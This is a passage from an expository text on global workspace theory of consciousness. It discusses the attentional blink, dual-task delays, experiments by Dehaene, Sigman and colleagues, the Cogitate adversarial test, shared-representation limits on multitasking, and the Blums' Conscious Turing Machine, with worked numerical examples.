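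If Dehaene and Naccache are right, the workspace matters for conflicts that the brain has no established way to resolve. Before entering a laboratory, few people have had to ignore a word to name the colour of its ink, so evolution and practice are unlikely to have provided a connection for this. The simulated network could find a solution because some workspace units happened to connect to both the colour and word pathways. This is a reason for the workspace to have wide connections, but the incompatible demands on the mouth require only that rival rules for the mouth exclude each other.

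Redgrave and colleagues do give a reason for a body-wide contest. People can walk and chew gum at the same time because the legs and the jaw have separate competitions, but this separation also lets them walk forwards while looking backwards, which is usually unwise. Redgrave and colleagues therefore add at least one higher level of control, which chooses between combinations of actions. At the top of their hierarchy, a single overall aim wins, such as feeding or escape. An animal could follow that rule strictly while its specialists shared any number of compatible facts about its surroundings.

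## The attentional blink: how one content shuts out another

People can miss a fact that arrives at the wrong moment, even if it conflicts with nothing else they know. Psychologists show a volunteer a rapid stream of letters and words and ask her to report two targets, T1 and T2. If T2 appears roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after T1, she often misses it, as if her attention had blinked. She usually sees both if T2 appears later, or at the same time as T1.

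Her brain still processes the missed word extensively. *The Neuronal Workspace Model* (Changeux and Dehaene, 2008) cites recordings by Vogel and colleagues (1998) in which a missed T2 produced the electrical waves that accompany visual analysis and the processing of meaning, but not the P300, a later wave that researchers link to updating working memory.

T1 seems to have this effect only if the volunteer is conscious of it. In *Consciousness at a Price*, Lamy (2017) reports that conscious perception of the first event was necessary and sufficient for the blink, whereas spatial attention to that event was neither. This fits the idea that T1 keeps T2 out by occupying the workspace.

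### A simulated blink

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003), in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data*, simulated the blink with a network of spiking neurons arranged in four levels, A to D. A and B correspond to early visual areas, and C and D to higher areas, including parts of the temporal and frontal cortex. At every level, some neurons respond to T1 and others to T2, but the two groups inhibit each other only in C and D. Short connections carry signals from each level to the next one up, and long connections carry signals from the higher levels back to all those below.

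When T1 appears alone, a brief burst of activity, called the feedforward sweep, travels up from A to D. The higher levels then send amplifying signals back down, and about 80 milliseconds later the T1 neurons in A and B begin to fire steadily. These neurons and the higher levels then keep each other active, a state called ignition. Changeux and Dehaene expect that in a larger network ignition would spread through the entire workspace, and they propose that this spread allows a person to report T1.

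If T2 appears while the T1 neurons are firing steadily, its burst passes through A and B as usual, but in C and D the T1 neurons inhibit the neurons that respond to T2. The burst goes no further, so the higher levels send back no amplification and the activity fades. If T2 appears after the T1 activity has died down, it ignites normally. The higher levels therefore respond to T2 either strongly or hardly at all.

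### Two units and a tipping point

A model with only two units, one for each target, is enough to show why. Each unit has an activity between 0 and 1. At every step, each unit's new activity is

a × own activity − b × rival's activity + input − 0.5

where a is the strength with which the unit excites itself and b the strength with which its rival inhibits it. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

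Suppose first that a is 2 and that there is no rival and no further input. If a burst has raised the unit's activity to 0.6, it goes to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1, where it stays. If the burst has raised it only to 0.4, it falls to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. The threshold is 0.5 because self-excitation doubles the activity's distance from 0.5 at each step. This is a simple version of ignition, in which the unit either dies down or reaches its maximum and stays there after the input has gone.

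Now add a rival, set b to 2 as well, and give the units steady inputs of 0.80 and 0.78. Both start at 0.

| Step | Unit with input 0.80 | Unit with input 0.78 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs differ by only 2.5%, but after four steps one unit is fully active and the other is silent. A unit with a small lead excites itself more and inhibits the other unit more, so each step multiplies the gap by a + b (4 here) and then adds the difference between the inputs.

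If a + b is less than 1, the gap stops growing and the result is a blend. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, both units stay active, settling at about 0.34 and 0.30, and their activities roughly reflect their inputs.

Exclusion also requires inhibition to be strong enough relative to self-excitation. With a = 2 and b = 1, both units reach 1 after seven steps and stay there while the inputs last. But if one unit is already at 1 when the other's input of 0.78 arrives, the second unit's total is 0.78 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.72, so it never becomes active. The same connections can therefore admit two contents that arrive together but block one that arrives after the other.

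Human volunteers show much the same pattern, and Changeux and Dehaene report that their simulation also produced sustained firing for both targets when they appeared simultaneously. This counts against a strict limit of one item. The blink seems more likely to occur because nothing new can enter the workspace while an earlier content is still active.

In this model, inhibition lets one content exclude another. Without it, every content that crossed the tipping point would stay active. Self-excitation raises a unit's activity above what its input supplies and keeps the unit active after the input stops. A unit without self-excitation could still inhibit its rival, but only while its input lasted. The blink also requires the winning unit's activity to end eventually, which never happens in the two-unit model. The neurons in the larger simulation also include adaptation, which makes them fire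 less readily after they have been active for a while.

### Thoughts that block sights

Internally generated content can also block a stimulus. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated a similar network with spontaneous activity. Occasionally, one of many possible patterns ignited without any stimulus. A stimulus that arrived during such an ignition activated the lower areas but did not reach the higher ones, although the same stimulus reached them before and after the ignition.

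They use this to explain inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something in plain view. It would also mean that a daydream could briefly keep a driver from noticing a road sign.

### Did the word fade or disappear?

The simulation led to a prediction about what volunteers would see. If the blink only weakened T2, the word should look fainter. If T2 either ignited or failed to, the word should be clearly visible on some trials and absent on others.

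Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, tested this by asking volunteers to rate the visibility of T2, a French number word, by moving a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". During the blink, volunteers mostly rated the word either invisible or about as visible as when they could ignore T1. The scale appeared less than 300 milliseconds after the word, so they are unlikely to have seen the word and then forgotten it.

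A further experiment varied how long the T2 word stayed on the screen, from 14 to 86 milliseconds (reprinted in full in Sergent, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience*, 2005). When T2 was the third item after T1 and lasted 57 milliseconds, the ratings had one peak at 0%, with 15.1% of all responses, and another at around 65%. When T2 was the eighth item, the peak at 0% was much smaller.

The researchers then tried to reconstruct the ratings from the blink period by mixing ratings from trials with a long gap between the targets and ratings from trials with no T2. The mixtures accounted for more than 86% of the variation at every duration. For words that lasted 43 or 57 milliseconds, both sets of ratings contributed significantly. So the blink seemed to remove the word completely on some trials and leave it intact on others.

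Brain recordings suggest that responses to seen and unseen words diverge at around 270 milliseconds. In another lecture from his course at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) presents a 2005 experiment by Sergent, Baillet and himself in which seen and unseen words produced the same early responses, at 96 and 180 milliseconds. The responses then diverged suddenly, and the difference became all-or-none in later waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds.

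Sergent and Dehaene suggest that small random differences in the initial burst, or in brain activity before the word appears, could determine which words ignite. They cite recordings in which monkeys' visual neurons were already more active 100 milliseconds before a stimulus that the animal went on to report. In the two-unit model, a random change of 0.03 in one input would be enough to change which unit wins.

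### Degrees of awareness

In the same experiment, the upper peak also moved smoothly towards higher visibility as T2 stayed on the screen for longer. Volunteers reported seeing first a few features, then single letters, then parts of the word and finally all of it. This confirms that they were willing to use the middle of the scale, which strengthens the case that the blink removes the word. But it also means conscious perception of a word can vary in degree.

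Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, challenges the sharp transition by comparing different ways of reporting what one has seen. On the rival view, conscious perception is a continuum of clarity, with vague experiences at its fringe. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, examine the same question for the blink. The choice of scale could matter a great deal, because a volunteer who vaguely saw something flash might put the cursor at zero if she could not read the word, but choose "a brief glimpse" if offered that description.

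Workspace theorists answer that a content can vary in richness but is either in the workspace or out of it. Dehaene and Naccache say the same of intensity in their 2026 commentary. On this view, a volunteer who sees a single letter has full access to that letter. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute from ratings alone, because a theorist can treat almost any intermediate rating as full access to very little information. A better test would look for two separate kinds of brain response to the same stimulus.

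### The same sound, heard or missed

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, did this with hearing. Twenty volunteers listened for vowels in continuous noise while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Some vowels were easy to hear, some were very hard, and others were close to the limit of what the volunteers could hear.

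An average response cannot show whether a stimulus is partly processed on every trial or fully processed on half of them. Suppose full activity is 1 and a barely audible vowel produces an average of 0.5. The brain could be responding at 0.5 every time, with no variation, or at 1 on half the trials and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If there is a tipping point, responses should therefore vary most for sounds near the limit of hearing, where the outcome is least certain, and less for much louder or quieter ones.

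Sergent and colleagues found this pattern in volunteers' ratings of how audible vowels were. For all twenty volunteers, the ratings varied most near the limit. Ratings of these sounds formed two groups, one near 0% and one above 50%. Brain responses showed no such peak in variability in the first 200 milliseconds, but one appeared from about 250 to 300 milliseconds onwards. The dynamics were similar in a separate session, when volunteers heard the sounds without having to respond. When the researchers asked at random moments what the volunteers had been conscious of, the late activity also helped predict their answers.

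This is good evidence for a tipping point that does not depend on making a report. It is weaker evidence for the workspace as the neuronal theory describes it, because some of the frontal activity was missing when volunteers had no task. It also provides little evidence of exclusion, because each vowel was played in noise but without a competing vowel, and a single self-exciting unit could produce the same two kinds of response without any competition.

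### When the picture disappears

A much larger experiment tested whether ignition occurs where and when workspace theorists expect. The Cogitate Consortium brought together workspace theorists and supporters of integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself and occurs mainly towards the back of the brain. Both sides agreed in advance which results would count against their theories, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

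Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with fMRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy.

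Workspace theorists expected the prefrontal cortex to ignite briefly, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared. Its activity would then return to normal, while the brain kept the picture in a silent form, perhaps through temporary changes in the connections between neurons. When the picture disappeared, a second ignition would update the workspace with the blank screen.

The results fit the first half of the prediction fairly well. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared. From the prefrontal activity, the researchers could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time (chance was 50%), but only for about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Using activity from the back of the brain, they were right more than 95% of the time, for roughly as long as the picture was on the screen.

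The second ignition did not appear. None of the 655 electrodes responded as predicted both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, although the same analysis found that pattern at ten other electrodes in visual areas. A less restrictive search found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both events, but it did so after 0.15 seconds, earlier than predicted. The consortium thinks its methods were probably sensitive enough, because they detected strong prefrontal responses when the same pictures appeared.

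The researchers also found no information in the prefrontal cortex about which particular face or object people saw, and hardly any about which way a face was turned. They ask whether the region broadcasts all conscious contents or only some, such as categories. The results also seriously challenged integrated information theory, because the sustained synchrony it predicts at the back of the brain did not appear.

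Workspace theorists can reply that participants may not have been conscious of the disappearance. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which describes similar experiments planned for monkeys and mice, likewise says that the workspace theory makes no strong prediction about the end of a stimulus when the end is irrelevant to the task, because the animal may not notice it. If the animal notices the end on only some trials, the recordings might again fall into two groups.

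The reply is plausible for someone who is watching for a particular face and has no reason to care when a letter vanishes. But workspace theorists had agreed to the original prediction for such pictures, so the reply saves the theory by weakening that prediction. Experimenters could test the reply by asking people to report when each picture disappears. If the prefrontal cortex still didn't respond, the reply would fail.

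Like the vowels, the pictures appeared one at a time, so the experiment did not test whether one content excludes another. But the idea of silent storage creates a puzzle for the account of the blink. In the 2003 simulation, T1 keeps T2 out because T1's neurons are still firing. If a picture can remain conscious for a second after the prefrontal neurons stop firing, another content could ignite during that time. Either the new ignition removes the first content from consciousness, or people can be conscious of several contents that entered one after another. If they can, winner-take-all entry would not imply that the workspace holds only one content.

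### What would exclusion be good for?

The evidence supports a competitive mechanism fairly well, but the simulation cannot show why the brain would have one. Dehaene and colleagues assumed that active workspace neurons inhibit others, making them unavailable for new stimuli, and showed that this assumption leads to a blink. They did not compare the network with one that could hold both targets, or measure whether exclusion improved its performance on any task.

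For the volunteer, the blink is a failure. The experimenter asked for both targets, she could have reported one after the other, and the word she missed did not contradict anything. The need for a coherent interpretation doesn't explain why she had to miss it, and neither does the need to choose one action.

Exclusion might, however, protect T1 while other specialists use it. If specialists need a few hundred milliseconds to name T1 and store it in memory, something has to stop the next letter in the rapid stream from overwriting it. Self-excitation could preserve T1, and inhibition could keep later letters from interfering. On this view, people sometimes miss T2 because the inhibition that gives specialists time to use T1 also keeps T2 out.

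But a workspace could protect T1 without being limited to one content. A store with several slots could lock T1's slot and put T2 in the next one. People can see two simultaneous targets, which suggests that the brain can sometimes keep more than one item active. To justify full exclusion, a theorist would have to show that two active contents interfere with each other even when they are compatible and arrive separately, for instance because both need the same neurons. The blink would then result from shared machinery, and inhibition would serve to limit the interference.

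## Two tasks at once: coordination, or the price of shared machinery

When two tasks arrive close together, people often do the second one late instead of missing it. Suppose a volunteer presses keys with her left hand to report whether a tone is high or low, and with her right hand to report whether a number is large or small. If the number appears just after the tone, she responds to the number more slowly than if it had appeared alone, but she responds to the tone about as quickly as usual. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

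The standard explanation divides each task into a perceptual stage, a central stage that chooses the response, and a motor stage that carries it out. Suppose these take 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds, so either task alone takes 400 milliseconds. The perceptual and motor stages can overlap with any stage of the other task, but only one central stage can run at a time. The table gives times in milliseconds, counted from the start of the first task except in the last row.

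| | Task 1 | Task 2, starting at 50 | Task 2, starting at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual stage | 0–100 | 50–150 | 200–300 |
| Wait | none | 150–300 | none |
| Central stage | 100–300 | 300–500 | 300–500 |
| Motor stage | 300–400 | 500–600 | 500–600 |
| Time from own stimulus to response | 400 | 550 | 400 |

The second response comes at 600 in both cases, so showing the second stimulus 150 milliseconds earlier gains the volunteer nothing. In general, the second task waits for

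P1 + C1 − delay − P2

milliseconds if this number is positive. P1 and C1 are the lengths of the first task's perceptual and central stages, P2 is the length of the second task's perceptual stage, and the delay is the time between the two stimuli.

A tone and a number do not contradict each other, so the need for a coherent interpretation cannot explain the wait. Competition for the same muscles cannot explain it either, since each task uses a different hand. According to *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, the delay appears even when the tasks share neither a sense nor a set of muscles. It also appears with activities as different as choosing a response and mentally rotating a shape. Workspace theorists can still attribute the delay to the need for coordination. The main alternative is that the two tasks rely on the same machinery somewhere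 between the senses and the muscles.

### Which stage has to wait?

The timeline can show which stage a particular difficulty affects. Suppose the stimuli are 50 milliseconds apart and a difficulty lengthens the second task's perceptual stage by 50 milliseconds. That stage now ends at 200 milliseconds instead of 150, but the central stage could not have started before 300 anyway, so the response is no later. If the difficulty lengthens the central stage by 50 milliseconds instead, the response comes 50 milliseconds later.

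Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, applied this logic to a tone task and a number task. Volunteers decided whether a tone was high or low and whether a number was larger or smaller than 45. Sixteen people received the tone first and another sixteen the number first, with delays from 0 to 1,025 milliseconds. The researchers made the number task harder by spelling the number out as a word, choosing a number within 12 of 45, or asking for two taps on the key instead of one. The table shows how many milliseconds each change added.

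| Change | Number first: added to number response | Number first: added to tone response, short delays | Number second: added to number response, short delays | Number second: added to number response, long delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word instead of digits | 74 | 87 | no significant effect | 68 |
| Number close to 45 | 91 | 100 | 86 | 92 |
| Two taps | 175 | no significant effect | 255 | 215 |

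Spelling the number out delayed the response to a tone that came after it. When the number came second, the extra time fell within the existing wait and didn't delay the response further. Both results are expected if spelling the number out affects perception. A number close to 45 also delayed the response to a following tone, but when the number came second, it slowed the number response even at short delays, so it must affect the central stage. Adding a second tap slowed only the response that included it, which suggests that it affects the motor stage.

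In Sigman and Dehaene's model, the central stage accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so this stage should account for most of the variation in response times. They tested this in a separate experiment in which ten people did only the number task. The second tap added 249 milliseconds to the average response time but 1.4 milliseconds to the standard deviation, while closeness to 45 added 41 milliseconds to the average and 19 to the standard deviation. For digits and a single tap, Sigman and Dehaene estimate that the central stage took about 550 milliseconds and the other two stages together took 180.

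The simple timeline does not explain why, even at the longest delay, people took 720 milliseconds to respond to the tone when it came first but only 518 when it came second. Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, report evidence that people need time to set themselves up for a task, in addition to any wait for the central stage. But a set-up time that is the same at every delay would not explain why the second response gets slower as the stimuli move closer together.

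### Late or lost

Workspace theorists would like the central stage to be where a content becomes conscious. The attentional blink can test this, because people miss the second stimulus altogether during the blink. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2011), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, produced both effects with the same stimuli. Volunteers heard a high or low tone and then, 100 to 900 milliseconds later, saw a Y or a Z in a rapid stream of other letters. They had to respond to the tone first and then to the letter, as fast as possible. They responded late to the letter on some trials and not at all on others.

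When the delay shrank from 200 to 100 milliseconds, the letter response took about 100 milliseconds longer, much as the timeline predicts. At the shortest delay, when people responded slowly to the tone, they also tended to respond slowly to the letter (the average correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.18 at the longest delay). People were also more likely to miss the letter when they responded slowly to the tone.

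Meanwhile, the researchers recorded the magnetic fields of the volunteers' brains. Two early responses, at about 270 and 350 milliseconds after the letter, kept their usual timing however recently the tone had sounded. The first already differed between the target letter and the others in the stream. Two later responses, which normally peaked at about 430 and 550 milliseconds, were delayed by the tone task. The last involved large parts of the frontal cortex. When volunteers missed the letter, the two early responses were much the same as on late trials, but the two later ones were far weaker.

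So the stage that delays one response seems to be the same stage that a missed letter never reaches. Marti and colleagues explain the difference with a sensory buffer, which briefly holds the letter while the central stage is busy. If the trace in the buffer halved every 100 milliseconds, about 35% would be left after the second stimulus's 150-millisecond wait in the timeline with stimuli 50 milliseconds apart. If the first task's central stage took 500 milliseconds instead of 200, the wait would be 450 milliseconds and only about 4% would be left, perhaps too little to use.

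The brain analysis included ten people. Marti and colleagues excluded six others because they rarely missed the letter, although these six showed the usual delay. Their buffers may have lasted longer, but the experiment doesn't show this. The case for a common stage is therefore weaker for people who rarely miss the letter.

### Why take turns?

A limited central stage could split its capacity between two tasks instead of making one wait. Suppose the two central stages in the timeline each run at half speed whenever they overlap. The first runs alone from 100 to 150 milliseconds, then slows and finishes at 450. The second then speeds up and finishes at 500. The responses come at 550 and 600, compared with 400 and 600 in a queue, so splitting delays the first response by 150 milliseconds and doesn't speed up the second.

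This is a good reason to take turns if there is too little capacity for both tasks, though it doesn't explain why capacity is so limited. It also lets researchers tell a queue from a split. In both experiments, the response to the first stimulus took about the same time whether the second came soon or late, as a queue predicts. Marti and colleagues also found that the late brain responses to the letter were delayed but not significantly longer.

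However, the experimenters had told people to respond to the tone first, and this instruction might lead people to do the tasks one after the other even if they could work on both at once. Some researchers therefore prefer a model in which one task dominates at any moment while the other makes a little progress in the background.

### A slow machine built from fast parts

The need for coordination is a positive reason for the queue. *The Brain's Router*, which describes a simulation of the central stage, starts from the fact that people can link specialists in new combinations. For example, following the instruction "respond with the right hand to the red square" requires the specialists for colour, shape and hand movement to work together. Each step in a new chain takes 100 to 500 milliseconds and ties up much of the brain.

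If the screen shows a red circle and a blue square, the colour specialist might process the circle while the shape specialist processes the square. Their outputs would be "red" and "square", and the right hand would respond to a red square that isn't there. A workspace that admits one object at a time prevents this mistake, because everything it broadcasts at any moment belongs to the same object.

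The second part of the argument is about order. Suppose someone has to add 2 to a number and then decide whether the result is larger than 5. If the number is 4, the right answer is "larger", since 4 + 2 = 6. But a comparison specialist that starts before the addition has finished will compare 4 with 5 and produce "smaller". Each result therefore needs to replace the previous one everywhere before the next step begins.

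*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) builds a theory of conscious reasoning on this idea. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads one symbol at a time from a tape, follows a rule, and changes what is on the tape. Alan Turing based it on a person doing a calculation. In the brain version, the contents of memory serve as the tape, and many rules, such as "if the marker is green, search for a green disc", compete in parallel. When the neurons for one rule reach a threshold, that rule ignites and its effects spread widely. These effects change the contents of memory, which starts a new competition. Each step takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds.

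Zylberberg and colleagues illustrate this with recordings from monkeys that had to trace a curve to a coloured marker and then look at a disc of the same colour. Neurons in V1 first responded 41 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Activity for the correct curve had increased at 192 milliseconds, and activity for the matching disc at 435. The search could not usefully start until the trace had supplied a colour. Within each step, though, many neurons worked at once.

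A threshold at every step also keeps errors from building up. Suppose ten steps each pass on a 0 or a 1, and each adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the value is rounded only at the end, the standard deviation grows to about 0.47, and rounding to 0 or 1 gives the wrong answer about 15% of the time. If every step rounds its result before passing it on, the final answer is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. Selecting a single winner at each step does this rounding, which is a good reason for winner-take-all selection within a chain, even when letting the losing option through would do no harm.

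People keep to this order only roughly. According to Zylberberg and colleagues, people who have to add 2 and then compare the result with 5 seem to start comparing before they finish adding. Activity too weak to trigger a rule can also influence later steps. Comparing a number with 45 seems to need the central stage, yet the earlier experiment with hidden numbers suggested that people can compare a number with 5 unconsciously. Weak activity may help explain this, since a hidden number might push the competition part of the way without winning it. If so, a comparison can begin outside the workspace, and the bottleneck lies in completing it.

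### Two chains instead of one

The coordination argument explains why the second step of a task has to wait for the first. It is much less clear why the number task has to wait for the tone task, because neither uses the other's result. A kitchen can make soup and dessert at the same time, even though the steps of each recipe must be done in order.

One possible reason for taking turns is that specialists would otherwise confuse the two chains. Suppose a volunteer compares one number with 45 using her left hand and another with 5 using her right. If the message "larger" reaches the specialists controlling both hands, nothing in it indicates which hand should respond. The brain could label every message with its task, but then every specialist would have to read and preserve the labels. Taking turns makes labels unnecessary, because every message in circulation belongs to the current task.

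This strengthens the case for a queue between similar tasks. It works less well for a tone and a number, because "high" and "larger" are different messages and could reach the hands without labels. To explain that delay too, we have to assume that specialists generally cannot keep two chains apart even when the messages differ, which doesn't follow from the idea of coordination.

### Finding what is relevant

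A new task also requires the right knowledge, which could be anywhere in the mind. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, ask how anyone finds what is relevant without checking everything she knows. They retell Dennett's story of a robot that must rescue an object from a room with a bomb in it. Its designers program it to ignore irrelevant consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while the robot is still listing thousands of things to ignore.

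Shanahan and Baars reply that the robot is badly designed because one central process examines every possibility in turn. In a workspace, specialists do this work in parallel. When someone looks at an inkblot, a specialist for elephant shapes responds strongly and competes for the workspace, so she doesn't have to check for a face, then a butterfly, and so on. If that specialist wins, the broadcast lets other specialists add information about elephants.

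Shanahan and Baars develop the point with computer models of analogy. A program called MAC/FAC (for "many are called, few are chosen") first uses a crude filter that needs little computation to pick a manageable number of promising memories, then compares these carefully with the current problem. Another program, LISA, retrieves memories in parallel but matches their parts to the problem one small piece at a time. Shanahan and Baars prefer LISA partly because some other models hold more possible matches at once than human working memory realistically could.

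The parallel search provides most of the solution, and would do so with a large workspace too. But the argument gives some support to a small one. With 1,000 specialists and one message per cycle, each specialist has one message to check. If all 1,000 could broadcast at once, each would have 1,000 messages to check and would face a version of the robot's problem. Checking four messages per cycle would add little difficulty. Relevance is therefore a reason to admit only a few contents, but a weak reason to admit only one.

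### The price of shared machinery

On the rival account, the brain has to take turns because its tasks share parts, and doing so has no benefit of its own. In *Multitasking vs. multiplexing*, Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014) ask why people can usually do only one task at a time when the tasks require control, meaning deliberate guidance that overrides habit. The prefrontal cortex, which supports control, contains roughly three billion neurons, so a shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the reason. Their explanation is that tasks interfere when they use the same internal representations, and control prevents this by limiting how many tasks run at once.

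Suppose the volunteer in the Stroop task, who sees the word "red" in green letters, has to name the colour aloud and press a key for the word's meaning at the same time. The two tasks use different inputs (colour and word) and different outputs (speech and hand), so she could do both at once if they were the only tasks she had ever learned.

But she has also learned to read aloud, so the word representation is connected to speech. That representation is active because she needs it for the key, and she is ready to speak because she has to name the colour. As a result, "red" competes with "green" to be spoken. The two tasks share nothing directly, but they interfere because of a third task, reading aloud, which she isn't trying to do.

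The same reasoning applies to a larger network with ten input and ten output representations, where each task is a connection from one input to one output. Control can switch representations on and off but cannot switch off a single connection. Tasks can then run together only if they share no input or output and no other learned task connects the input of one to the output of another.

| Tasks the network has learned | Most tasks it can run at once |
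|---|---|
| 10 (each input connects to its own output) | 10 |
| 20 (each input also connects to the next output, round in a ring) | 6 |
| 100 (every input connects to every output) | 1 |

Each new skill makes the network more useful but adds routes along which tasks can interfere. Making the network larger doesn't solve this. If each of 1,000 inputs is connected to each of 1,000 outputs, the network can perform a million tasks, but still only one at a time. Feng and colleagues similarly found that even modest overlap between tasks can sharply reduce how many a network can perform at once, and that this limit depends little on the network's size.

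A brain could avoid the interference by keeping separate representations for each task. The ten-by-ten network could then run up to ten tasks at once, one for each output, but it would need to learn 100 input representations instead of ten. With shared representations, a child who has learned to read digits aloud can soon press the right button in a lift, because she doesn't have to learn the digits again. In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Öczimder and colleagues (2018) suggest that limits on multitasking may come from this trade-off.

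*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* describes an ideal learner that chooses between shared and separate representations to earn the most reward. The best choice depends partly on how long the learner will need the tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose that shared representations take 5 days to learn and then earn one unit of reward a day, while separate ones take 50 days and then earn two units a day, because the learner can do two tasks at once. After T days, shared representations have earned T − 5 and separate ones 2 × (T − 50), which are equal at T = 95. A learner that will need the tasks for less than about three months therefore earns more by sharing, even though it must do them one at a time.

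### How far apart are the two accounts?

A global workspace resembles the last row of the table. It lets any content reach any specialist, so it provides a route from every input to every output. If all those routes pass through the same shared representations, two contents that enter together will interfere. This would supply the premise the coordination argument needed, that each part can receive only one message at a time. Sigman and Dehaene come close to this view when they suggest that the bottleneck may exist because the system that accumulates evidence is spread widely through the brain and largely shared between tasks, so one task has to take over all of it.

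The accounts still differ on what the small workspace is for. The coordination argument holds that specialists work better because they all attend to one content, while the shared-representation account holds that they work better because they share what they have learned, with the drawback that they can handle only one content at a time. If they could share without interference, there would be no reason to keep the limit under the second account.

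The two accounts also make different predictions for beginners. If new tasks always need the workspace, then when a person does any two of them at once, one should have to wait for the other. If interference comes from overlap, two new tasks with little overlap should run together from the start. But it is hard to say in advance which tasks overlap. A tone task and a number task can both require a judgement of "more" or "less" and a key press, even though tones and numbers seem to have little in common. Unless researchers can measure such overlap before they measure the delay, they can always find some afterwards, and the overlap account will fit any result.

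### When practice removes the delay

Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2001 that practice can lead to nearly perfect time sharing, in which people do two tasks together almost as well as they do each one alone. Sigman and Dehaene describe such cases as rare but well attested. These cases show that people can sometimes choose two responses at once, unless the bottleneck is still there but hidden.

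Practice could hide the bottleneck by shortening the central stage. In the original timeline, suppose practice cuts this stage from 200 milliseconds to 50, with the stimuli still 50 milliseconds apart. The first task's central stage now ends at 150 milliseconds, exactly when the second task's perceptual stage ends, so the second task doesn't have to wait. The central stages may not overlap even when the stimuli are simultaneous. Sigman and Dehaene estimate that people need 150 to 220 milliseconds longer to perceive a written number than a tone, so the tone's central stage could end before the number's begins. To rule out a hidden bottleneck, experimenters need to choose delays at which the two central stages would have to overlap.

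If the delay does disappear, workspace theorists can say that practice has created a direct route from stimulus to response. In the 1998 simulation of the Stroop task, the workspace likewise became inactive once the colour pathway was strong enough. Sigman and Dehaene attribute most of the variation in response times to the central stage, so they also predict that a task someone performs with almost constant timing will be immune to interference from other tasks.

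On the shared-representation account, practice gives the two tasks separate representations. This explains the result equally well, but it suggests that practising the tasks together should help more than practising each on its own. A person who practises them separately never experiences the interference, so she has little reason to separate their representations. A direct route, however, could develop just as well from practising one task at a time. Experimenters could give two groups the same number of trials, one with the tasks together and one with them apart, and then test both groups on the pair. If separate practice removed the delay just as well, this would favour the workspace account.

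## Machines built with a small workspace: what the limit does when it can be varied

Engineers can change how many items an artificial workspace holds, and how many specialists may write to it, while leaving the rest of the machine the same. Nobody can do this with a human volunteer, for example by giving her workspace room for a second item to see whether she does better.

### A tournament for one place

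*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2021) mathematically defines the Conscious Turing Machine, which has room for exactly one content and isn't intended to model the brain. It has more than ten million specialist processors and a short-term memory that holds a single "chunk". A chunk contains a message about as long as a line of English, the address of the processor that sent it, and a weight, which is that processor's estimate of the message's importance. About ten times a second, every processor submits a chunk, and the short-term memory broadcasts one winner to all of them.

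The chunks meet in pairs, as players do in a tennis tournament, but chance decides each match. In the simplest version, if two chunks have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability

a / (a + b)

and the winner carries the combined strength a + b into the next round. Its message stays the same.

Suppose processors A, B, C and D submit chunks with weights 8, 4, 2 and 2, and the first round pairs A with B and C with D. A beats B with probability 8/12 and enters the final with their combined weight, 12. The winner of the other match enters with a weight of 4, so A wins the final with probability 12/16. A's overall chance is 8/12 × 12/16 = 0.50, which is its share of the total weight. If the first round pairs A with C instead, A's chance is 8/10 × 10/16, which is also 0.50.

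Now suppose each winner keeps only its own weight. A still beats B with probability 8/12, but in the final it beats a chunk of weight 2 with probability 8/10, so its overall chance of winning is 0.53. With the other pairing, that chance is 0.57.

| Rule and first-round pairs | A (8) | B (4) | C (2) | D (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner carries the sum, any pairs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
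| Winner keeps its own weight, A–B and C–D | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Winner keeps its own weight, A–C and B–D | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Blum and Blum state a theorem that if strengths add up in this way, every chunk's probability of winning equals its share of the total, wherever it starts in the tree. Other rules can fail. If good and bad news had opposite signs and could cancel, chunks of +100 and −100 that met in the first round would leave a winner with a strength of 0, which would then lose to a chunk of weight 1. Under this rule, someone who spotted a ten-dollar bill just as another person picked it up would be conscious of neither the pleasure nor the disappointment.

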